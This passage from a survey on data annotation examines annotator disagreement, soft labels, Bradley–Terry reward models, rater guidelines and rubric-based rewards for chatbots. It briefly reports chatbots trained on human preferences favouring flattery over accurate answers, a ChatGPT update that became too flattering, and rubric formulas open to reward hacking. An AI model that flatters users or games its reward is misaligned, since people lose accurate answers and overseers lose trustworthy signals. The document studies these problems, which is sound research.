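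However, the new vote shares were stable. When a separate group of people gave 100 labels to each of 200 SNLI pairs, the distance between the two groups' vote shares was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest language model at the time had a distance of 0.22 from the human vote shares. The two groups chose the same majority label for 94% of these pairs, and for 86% in a similar test with MultiNLI.

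The models of the time labeled about 90% of pairs correctly where annotators agreed most, and about half where they agreed least. Most of the errors the models shared were therefore on pairs that annotators disagreed about. A model that scores slightly higher on such pairs may only have become better at guessing which label the majority chose.

### Whose judgements the merged label represents

Discarding disagreement matters more if the same annotators are repeatedly outvoted. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well each annotator's answers matched the majority labels in three datasets, on hate speech, sentiment and emotions. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators.

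These figures could mean that merging the labels discards the views of a third of the annotators, but there are other explanations. Kappa falls when a label is rare, as "disgust" probably is in a dataset with 28 emotions. The sentiment annotators labelled only 40 texts each on average, so many individual scores will be low by chance. On the other hand, counting an annotator's own vote among only about four per text makes that person look closer to the majority than they are.

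The sentiment dataset also recorded annotators' race, gender and political affiliation. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), while differences by gender and political affiliation were not. The racial difference is small, though, compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The test also seems to use 2,390 data points, more than the number of annotators, so the p-value warrants some caution. The data support the claim that merged labels can represent one group slightly better than another, but not that a typical Black annotator's view is missing from the dataset.

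Averages like these can hide larger differences on particular texts, especially insults aimed at a small group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that the people a statement targets are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, because it affects them most and they are likely to have relevant experience. But majority vote gives a small group almost no influence. If a group makes up 2% of the annotators and five people label each post, there is a 90% chance that nobody from the group sees a given post, and a less than 0.01% chance that its members form a majority. *Dealing with Disagreements* gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly young people who do online annotation work.

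Fleisig and colleagues tested whether annotators' disagreement about offensive comments follows a pattern. They trained a model to predict each person's rating on a scale from 0 to 4. Given only the text, its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding the annotator's demographic details and answers to a short survey about their experiences online cut the error by 22%, to 0.69. The model also got 33% better at predicting how much a comment's ratings would vary. Because information about the annotators improved the predictions, their disagreement cannot be pure noise.

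An error of 0.69 points leaves most of each person's judgement unexplained. The survey answers alone helped as much as the demographic details alone, so what people have seen online seems to matter about as much as which groups they belong to. The experiment also can't show whether the targeted group should have the final say. Fleisig and colleagues defend giving it that power on moral grounds, but a client could accept this for insults and reject it for criticism of a religion, for example.

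### How much of the disagreement is error

Some disagreement between annotators is not worth preserving. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect labels for sentences like "She began the book", where readers have to infer the missing activity, such as reading or writing. Annotators disagreed a lot, but usually only one label was correct. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario, and concludes that keeping the competing labels would not help in this case.

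*VariErr NLI* provides better evidence. Its four annotators reviewed their own labels and reasons, and found errors on 188 of the 500 items. All 500 came from the MultiNLI pairs that Nie and colleagues had relabelled. Treating every vote on those pairs as a legitimate opinion would have preserved many answers that the annotators who gave them no longer defended. But annotators stood by most of their labels. According to a later analysis by Chew and colleagues, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own.

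Self-review also fails when an annotator has misunderstood the task, because they will approve the same wrong label again. The annotators also saw one another's reasons, so some may have dropped a defensible answer after reading a more persuasive one.

Chew and colleagues used these data to estimate where disagreement comes from. They start with a model in which each item has one true label. The tendency of annotator i to label item j correctly on occasion t is:

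Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ stands for the true label, βⱼ for the difficulty of the item, ρᵢ for the annotator's lasting habits, and σᵢⱼₜ for temporary influences such as tiredness. A second function turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. To allow for more than one defensible answer, they replace the shared truth with a personal one:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term, δᵢⱼ, measures how far an annotator's settled reading of an item departs from the shared one. Dawid and Skene's method counts any such departure towards the annotator's error rate. With δᵢⱼ included, an annotator makes an error only by giving a label that doesn't match their own reading.

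The estimated error rate depended on how error was defined. When an error meant departing from the consensus, the rate was about 6% for ordinary items and 35% for ambiguous ones. When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, the rate was about 8% for ordinary items and 6% for ambiguous ones. Chew and colleagues infer that annotators regarded their own answers to ambiguous items as coherent even when others disagreed.

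This is plausible, but some of the pattern follows from the definition of "ambiguous". An item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it in the review, so ambiguous items will contain more departures from the consensus. They will also contain more self-approved labels, because an annotator who approves their own unusual label helps to make the item count as ambiguous.

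The third analysis concerns whether reviewer k accepted the label and reason that annotator i had given for item j:

logit P(accept) = α + annotatorᵢ + reviewerₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α sets the typical rate of acceptance, which was about 90%. The last term is positive if reviewer k accepts annotator i's answers more often than one would expect from the other terms. The variances show how much each source contributes:

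| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Reviewer (some accept more than others) | 1.16 |
| Item (some are harder for everyone) | 0.94 |
| Pair of annotator and reviewer | 0.23 |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits personal truths better than a single shared one, but their own criterion supports this less clearly than they suggest. They had written that under personal truths, the variances for annotators and for pairs should be much larger than the variance for items. Both were much smaller than the item variance, and only the variance in reviewers' strictness was larger. The pairs also include people reviewing their own labels, and anyone who favours their own answers would raise the pair variance without sharing an interpretation with anybody else. Chew and colleagues also note that two annotators can agree consistently because they use the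 same shortcut.

The data can't isolate every term in the equations. The two "occasions" in the first analysis are two ways of scoring the same answer, not two labelling sessions, so they contain no information about tiredness. No analysis directly estimates the fit between one annotator and one item, which would require repeated labels from the same person. The estimates of how much annotators differ are very rough because there were only four of them.

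The results show that error, difficult items and differences between people all contribute to disagreement in the same small dataset. A client who discards every minority vote to remove mistakes will also lose some defensible answers. Separating the two took about four review judgements for each original label, which few clients will pay for. A cheaper option is to ask annotators who fall below a cut-off to explain a few of their answers before removing them. Someone who clicked at random should struggle to explain them, although a language model can now write a plausible reason for almost any label.

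## Rating language-model answers: comparisons, guidelines and rubrics

Companies that build chatbots also ask raters to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The two answers and the recorded choice form a preference pair, and developers train language models on many thousands of these pairs. The record usually omits the rater's reason for the choice.

### How a choice becomes a score

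In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model that scores answers to prompts. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Raters supply choices, while the reward model needs scores. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the raters' choices.

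Suppose 100 raters compare a short answer, A, with a long one, B, and 60 prefer A. The best-fitting probability that a rater prefers A is 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If 80 prefer A, the gap is about 1.39.

Now suppose that 50 raters firmly want short answers and the other 50 just as firmly want long ones. The gap is ln(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero. It would also be about zero if all 100 raters saw no difference and clicked at random. A good chatbot could ask how much detail the user wants in the first case and give either answer in the second, but the reward model's scores don't distinguish the two cases.

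If only one rater judges each pair, the data can't show how raters would split on it. A single vote for A, taken alone, fits best with an infinitely large gap between the two answers' scores. But the reward model has to score many similar pairs, so votes for B on some of them reduce the gap. Even then, if the short answer wins in 60 of 100 similar pairs, that could mean that 40% of people prefer long answers, or that everyone agrees and the long answer was better in 40 of the pairs. If several raters judge each pair and always split 60–40 in favour of A, majority voting records 100 wins for A across 100 pairs, and training pushes the gap well past the 0.41 that matches a 60–40 split.

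### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out. Developers can forbid ties, discard them or count them in some other way. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three common treatments: ignoring a tie, counting it as half a win for each side, or counting it as a full win for both. Suppose 30 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 find them equally good:

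| Treatment of the 50 ties | A's share of the wins | Score gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 60% | 0.41 |
| Count half a win for each answer | 55% | 0.20 |
| Forbid ties, and the undecided pick at random | about 55% | about 0.20 |
| Forbid ties, and the undecided all pick the answer on the left (A) | 80% | 1.39 |

When half the raters are undecided, discarding ties makes A's lead look twice as large as counting each tie as half a win, because the undecided raters are left out of the total. Forbidding ties is harmless if undecided raters pick at random, but the gap becomes very large if they share a habit in how they choose.

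Statisticians have extended the formula to include ties. In Rao and Kupper's version, an answer wins only if its lead exceeds a threshold estimated from the data. For the votes above, this gives a gap of 0.27. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found benefits from including ties in training but had no human preference data that recorded them, because such data are expensive to collect.

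Some researchers also drop weak preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters could call an answer "much better", "slightly better" or "about the same". The "slightly better" choices were unstable when people repeated them, so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. This makes the test less noisy, but it doesn't measure whether a model identifies nearly equal answers.

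### Context that the reward model never receives

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Hidden context includes the rater's identity, mood and purpose.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer one point less useful to 80% of users and ten points more useful to the other 20%, the poorer students, because it affects whether they can afford college. On average the mention adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But each user's vote counts equally, however much the grant matters to them, so the comparisons come out 80–20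 against the mention and the reward model scores the answer without it 1.39 higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. The rule has some odd consequences. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer beats the other two, on average:

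| Answer | Everyone answers honestly | The 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

With honest raters, B gets the highest score, though 60% of them prefer A to B. B leads because everyone prefers it to C, so including a weak third answer decides the result. The larger group can make A win by falsely saying it prefers C to B. A paid rater who sees a few hundred pairs has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users who submit feedback might. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, which real projects only approximate.

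The instructions can be hidden context too. In one dataset from Anthropic, raters were asked to prefer helpful answers in some comparisons and harmless answers in others. Two people with identical views could therefore choose opposite answers to a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on all the comparisons is not given the instruction each person was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. The ranges showed where the two instructions conflicted. Penalising answers with wide ranges made the model much less likely to prefer harmful answers that users had tricked the chatbot into giving.

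### Why raters prefer different answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often raters disagreed in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers and could call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

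Users of the original HelpSteer2 could not have found this out. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), its creators first published only average scores and added the individual scores later. Zhang and colleagues note that the first release also excluded the examples with the most disagreement.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and judged what had divided the raters. A pair could have several causes, and the most common were:

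| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

One ambiguous prompt was a request for the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one answer, the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both answers are reasonable, and no rule about quality would settle which is better.

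Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. But they inferred the causes from the answers being compared, without asking the raters. If one answer was longer, for example, a disagreement could be attributed to a preference about length even if the rater who chose the longer answer was just tired.

Newer work suggests that individual raters are less consistent than this conclusion implies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each person gave to answers to similar prompts. The typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these prompt pairs in the widely used PRISM dataset, and on about a third in another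 dataset, PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified, since the prompts were not identical.

Suppose every rater has the same fixed preference but clicks the wrong answer 20% of the time. Each would then repeat an earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Four such raters would all agree on only 41% of pairs and split on the other 59%, even though their preferences are identical. A 39% rate of split votes is therefore weak evidence of lasting differences between people. This calculation doesn't show that the disagreement in MultiPref is mostly noise, because real mistakes are probably concentrated in close comparisons and the 68% comes from a small test. Stronger evidence of lasting differences comes from pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. These make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

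### How reward models and model judges treat a split

Bradley–Terry reward models failed to detect the disagreement, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the score gap was smaller for pairs that had strongly divided raters than for pairs on which they agreed. When one pair of each kind was picked at random, the models gave the divisive pair the smaller gap 44% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority vote made the models less decisive overall but no better at this test.

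Models that predicted a distribution of scores did somewhat better, at 55% to 65%, and the best of them were about as accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. They can help find disputed pairs but will still miss many.

Language models that act as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a model judge named a winner in 74% of the disputed pairs and 73% of those with a clear human preference, compared with 43% of the pairs that most raters had called a tie. The researchers also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge. In 21 of them, some models complied with a request and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a model asked the user what they meant, and the judge preferred a different response in five. A chatbot designed to ask about ambiguous requests would therefore score lower on the benchmark.

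### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what an overall rating measures. One group of online workers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. Another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. These refusals lowered the overall score the most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source text did.

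The style of an answer also affected the second group's error checks. The researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, hid these instructions from the raters, and checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

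Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show that raters reward tone, but the missed errors suggest that tone affects their judgement. The researchers' checks were not blind or independent, and the models are from 2023. Today's models make fewer obvious mistakes, which probably makes the remaining ones harder for a hurried rater to find.

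Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. In a 2023 Anthropic study, summarised in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, models trained on human preferences often chose well-written flattery over accurate answers that contradicted the user. In 2025, after an update made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison that users' feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Users gave this feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, with no guidelines to discourage flattery.

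### What the guidelines tell raters

Professional raters get guidelines, but outsiders mostly learn about them through leaks. In 2023, contractors who rated Google's chatbot Bard were told to rely on their current knowledge or a quick web search, and that a rigorous fact check was not required. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* gives an example from the training documents in which raters judged advice on doses of a blood-pressure drug. Under this rule, raters could easily accept a plausible but wrong dose as accurate.

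Late in 2024, Google changed a rule for people who rated its chatbot Gemini through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, according to internal guidance seen by the technology site TechCrunch. Raters had previously been told to skip tasks for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, according to Android Authority, they could not skip such prompts and had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could no longer skip.

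The new rule removes one of the opt-outs discussed under forced choice. A rater who doesn't know cardiology can still judge whether an answer is clear and well organised, and some clients may want exactly that. But if the rating is recorded as a judgement of the whole answer, an answer that is confidently wrong about a heart drug could get a high score. To use such ratings safely, a client would have to store which parts of the answer the rater understood.

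Google says that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). A misleading measurement can still affect which version of a model a company releases. According to the same report, the raters include generalists and "super raters", some of whom have doctorates. One rater had ten minutes for each task, which is very little time to check a specialised answer.

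The newest guide to become public is from OpenAI. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. According to the guide, answers should reflect an understanding of the user's intent, be helpful and accurate, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents instruct raters to discourage flattery and answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as human.

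The written summary is a useful addition to the interface. If two raters prefer different answers to the database prompt, their summaries can show whether they understood the request differently or had different tastes. This works only if OpenAI keeps the summaries with the ratings, and it is unclear from the report whether it does. The phrase "appropriately warm" leaves much more to the rater's judgment. Someone who finds most chatbots gushing will apply it differently from someone who finds them cold.

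Companies have also recruited more specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that coders, lawyers and investment bankers train models for companies such as OpenAI and Meta, through intermediaries that sometimes pay $150 an hour or more. This should reduce the number of people who rate answers they can't understand, but it doesn't guarantee that raters use their own judgement. Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

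### How a rubric adds up

A rubric replaces an overall impression with a written list of criteria. A grader, usually a language model, checks whether an answer meets each one, and software adds up the results. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, explains that rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer directly. Developers also use rubrics alongside automatic checks, for example to penalise mathematical answers that reach the right result through bad reasoning.

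Experts write the criteria for some rubrics, but models now write many. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model receives a question and a reference answer and produces criteria in four categories: essential, important, optional and "pitfall", which covers common mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models propose criteria, then merges them into one checklist. The people whose judgement the rubric is supposed to represent may therefore never see it.

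*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula. Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Blank answer |
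|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Asks what medicines the user takes | 3 | no | yes | no |
| Uses plain language | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Recommends a dose of a prescription drug | −5 | no | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.80** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

Answer 1 gets (5 + 2 + 5) / 15. The blank answer gets a third of the available reward for not recommending a drug. *V-Rubrics* (2026) avoids this by counting only the desirable criteria and cancelling the credit for them if one pitfall is confirmed. Under that rule the three answers would get 0.70, 0 and 0 from the rubric. The choice of formula determines how much the drug recommendation counts against an answer relative to the other criteria, and neither the doctor who wrote the criterion nor the rater who checks it makes that choice.

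Qualities that a rubric doesn't list have no effect on the reward. If Answer 1 also gives an invented telephone number for the local hospital, its reward is still 0.80, because no criterion mentions telephone numbers. Training on this rubric therefore doesn't reward a chatbot for getting the number right, though it does reward adding a question about medicines, even if the user has already listed them. A label missing from an annotator's menu has a similar effect, but people who compare two whole answers can react to something that nobody thought to list.

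### How well experts agree on rubric criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests medical answers against criteria written by physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians had made using 34 of these criteria. For each combination of conversation, answer and criterion, usually two physicians decided whether the answer met the criterion.

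The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but much of their agreement could have arisen by chance. They answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Pairs of physicians agreed on about 78%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.38. The paper also cites agreement of 55% to 75% from HealthBench's creators, both among physicians and between physicians and a model grader. Those figures are lower, presumably because the creators calculated agreement differently.

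Very little of the disagreement came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in their ratings, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in the ratings but at most 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting a few bad criteria would not solve the problem. The remaining 81.8% of the variance in the ratings includes both disagreement and real differences in quality between chatbot answers.

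Missing information had a clearer effect. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. The odds hardly changed when the uncertainty lay in medicine itself. Apparently, physicians can agree that an answer handles an open medical question well but fill in missing facts about a patient differently. Client teams could supply those facts, but this would reduce disagreement only slightly, because the factor explained about 3% of the variance.

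Criteria that require evaluation tend to be harder to apply than those that require only checking whether something is present. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for scoring with rubrics, reports disagreement on 27.9% of judgements about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% for criteria about depth or listing things. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user and 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view, though both estimates are imprecise because there were only 60 replies.

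Raters can still disagree on individual criteria when a judgement is split into many. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who scored students' written answers reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics. Finer scales can also make agreement harder. Two people who used a five-level rubric for *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) chose the same level 68% of the time, so the researchers based their results on a simpler yes-or-no distinction. They attribute the disagreement to the rubric rather than the raters, but it is hard to tell with only two raters.

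### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to ask raters to compare answers instead of scoring them. One rater may never give a 5 while another often gives it, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. Comparisons also don't require developers to define quality in advance, which is hard for poems or advice.

It is less clear whether comparisons produce more agreement than scores. Raters agreed more in HelpSteer2, which used scores, than in MultiPref, which used comparisons (weighted kappas of 0.39 and 0.27), but the prompts and raters also differed. Hosking and colleagues cite earlier work that found people agreed most when they saw several answers together and scored each one separately. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which changing the rating scale or the treatment of disagreement also changed how the trained model behaved.

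The best argument for written criteria is that other people can inspect them. Borgohain and Mariathas could examine where physicians disagreed because OpenAI had published HealthBench's criteria and the individual judgements. OpenAI also publishes its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, and says that one reason for doing so is public discussion. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against such specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its developer's rules 84% of the time, compared with 79% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Language models did the scoring, so the percentages depend on how those models interpreted the rules. Outsiders can run a similar check only on the leaked passages of the guidelines for Gemini's raters and Project Lily.

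## Keeping disagreement in the data: methods and costs

Keeping every annotator's judgement, as OpenAI did for HealthBench, preserves disagreement only among the answers the interface offers. A client who wants to find categories missing from those answers has to look for them while annotators are still working.

### Finding missing categories during the work

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that complete guidelines are often too expensive to write, even for simple concepts. Annotators fill gaps in the guidelines differently, and screening workers doesn't solve this because careful annotators may disagree too. The Revolt system uses these disagreements to find the gaps.

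Suppose a client wants pictures of cats. Several workers vote on each picture, and if they agree, their answer becomes the label. If they disagree, they write short explanations, read one another's, and sort the picture into a group such as "cartoon cats" or "lions", adding new groups where necessary. The client then decides whether each group counts as "cat".

One annotator might explain that the post about people who "ruin every street they move into" names no group, while another might explain that it obviously means immigrants. Both could put the post in a new category called "attacks on unnamed people". Without paying for new labels, the client could then count that category as hate speech when choosing posts for human moderators, but not when deleting posts automatically.

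In the experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without written guidelines, but they cost more than ordinary labels. For example, if three people vote on each of 1,000 pictures and disagree on 200, and all three then explain and sort those 200, the client pays for 600 explanations and 600 sorting decisions on top of the 3,000 votes. Each explanation also takes longer than a vote. The client saves money later if the definition changes, because the groups can be reused.

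Revolt collects explanations only for items on which annotators disagree. If four annotators all click "hate speech" because every other button fits worse, the system accepts the label without recording that reason. A client could catch some of these cases by also requesting explanations for a random sample of unanimous items.

Park (2024) tested a later tool, DynamicLabels, in which machine-learning practitioners revise a label set using labels that online workers have suggested. The tool helped the 16 participants understand and explore the workers' feedback and notice conflicts and unusual cases. These benefits help the person designing the labels, but may not lead to better models. The ReImageNet team also found that changing categories midway creates extra work, because earlier items may need rechecking.

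### Publishing the answers and the instructions

Keeping every annotator's answer costs almost nothing once the work is finished, because the client has already paid for them all. But other people can't interpret the answers without the instructions, which clients rarely publish. In *Thinking Like an Annotator*, Chang, Ferroni and colleagues (2023) tried and failed to obtain the instructions for COCO, ADE20K and OpenImages, three of the best-known image datasets. They also mention a dataset whose instructions told annotators not to label vehicles outside the drivable area, so the missing labels looked like carelessness.

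The researchers built a system that reconstructs instructions by picking typical pictures and descriptions for each category from the finished dataset. People who compared its output with the original instructions for a driving dataset preferred the reconstruction 44% of the time. However, the system doesn't produce negative examples, so its output couldn't have included the rule to ignore vehicles off the road. Reconstruction is therefore a poor substitute for publishing the original instructions.

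*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) offers a template for what to publish. It has questions about how the client designed the task, chose the annotators and the platform, analysed the answers, and plans to maintain the dataset. Answering two of the questions would fill large gaps in most datasets: what precise instructions annotators received, and how their individual answers relate to the final labels. Another question is which perspectives the client considered harmful to include and how it screened them out.

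The template comes with an invented case study about labelling 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The client wants personal judgements and deliberately leaves the definition of toxicity somewhat open, but excludes anyone who doesn't label certain tweets as toxic. These tweets are gold questions, and they cause the usual problems for annotators who disagree. The completed template lets people who use the dataset see that this filter existed and which way it probably shifted the labels, though it doesn't remove the problem. Díaz and colleagues don't measure whether the template changes what clients do.

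Publishing individual answers can expose the people who gave them. Suppose a dataset lists each annotator's gender (one of two), age band (one of five), nationality (one of ten) and ethnic group (one of five). That makes 500 possible combinations, so in a pool of 500 annotators, many will have a combination that no one else has. A colleague or employer who knows these facts about such an annotator could look up which posts about religion or immigration that person considered hateful. Díaz and colleagues warn about this risk and recommend telling annotators in advance how the client will store and publish their data.

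Clients can publish annotators' personal details in broader categories, or share them only with researchers who sign an agreement. They could also give each annotator a new ID for every batch, but then nobody could link one person's answers across the dataset, as some of the training methods below require.

The EU's AI Act requires some documentation of labelling for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in grading students. The list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary hate-speech filters on social networks. Developers of high-risk systems must manage their data appropriately, including how they annotate and label it, and must describe the labelling procedures in their technical documentation, which is for regulators, not the public. The Act doesn't require them to keep each annotator's answer or to publish the instructions.

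The text adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers need the current consolidated text to know which date applies to them.

### Training on vote shares

A developer who has the individual answers can turn them into a soft label. If two of three annotators call the street post hate speech, its soft label is 67% "hate speech" and 33% "not". Training then usually minimises the cross-entropy loss:

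loss = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

Here qₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k, and pₖ is the probability that the model gives to that label. With a majority vote, q is 1 for the winning label and 0 for the other. The table shows the loss for three predictions about the street post:

| Predicted probability of "hate speech" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
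| 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.54 |

When annotators disagree, training on the majority label still rewards the model for being almost certain. Soft labels record the share of votes each label received, and training on them penalises that certainty because the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match those shares.

Collecting more answers also corrects wrong labels, which makes it easy to overestimate the benefit of soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by training the same small neural networks on three sets of labels for the digit images described under forced choice: the official labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The results below are for LeNet, the most capable of the networks, on test images where annotators disagreed. Divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the share of annotators who chose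 each label, with 0 for a perfect match.

| Training labels | Handwritten digits: accuracy | Handwritten digits: divergence | Generated digits: accuracy | Generated digits: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Soft | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

For handwritten digits, the new majority labels didn't improve accuracy, so the gain of about three points came from the soft labels. For the generated digits, relabelling and soft labels each added 4.4 points. Divergence improved much more than accuracy. On images that everyone had labelled the same way, LeNet's divergence was nearly the same with soft labels as with the new majority labels.

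The researchers needed an average of six people per image, whereas an earlier study had used about 50. They reasonably conclude that large gains don't require 50, though they didn't test how much more 50 would have helped. Six answers still cost six times as much as one, and results from small digit-recognition networks may not hold for models that detect hate speech.

With even fewer annotators, the shares become very rough. If the population is evenly divided on a post, three randomly chosen people will all agree 25% of the time. In *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), three native speakers of Yorùbá labelled 436 texts as sarcastic or not, and they split 2–1 on 73 of them. With three annotators, each soft label could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

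The Yorùbá labels also show how much the share of annotators who choose a label depends on who the three annotators are. One annotator called 46% of the texts sarcastic and another only 31%. A discussion afterwards showed that all three recognised the same signs of sarcasm but required different amounts of evidence. A 67% label in this dataset may therefore just mean that the strictest annotator said no. Jimoh and colleagues kept the individual decisions, so other researchers can check this.

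The noise is less serious for training than it looks. The loss is proportional to the vote shares, so if some posts get too many "yes" votes by chance and similar posts get too few, the errors tend to cancel out. This doesn't correct for annotators who differ as a group from the population the developer cares about.

### A separate output for each annotator

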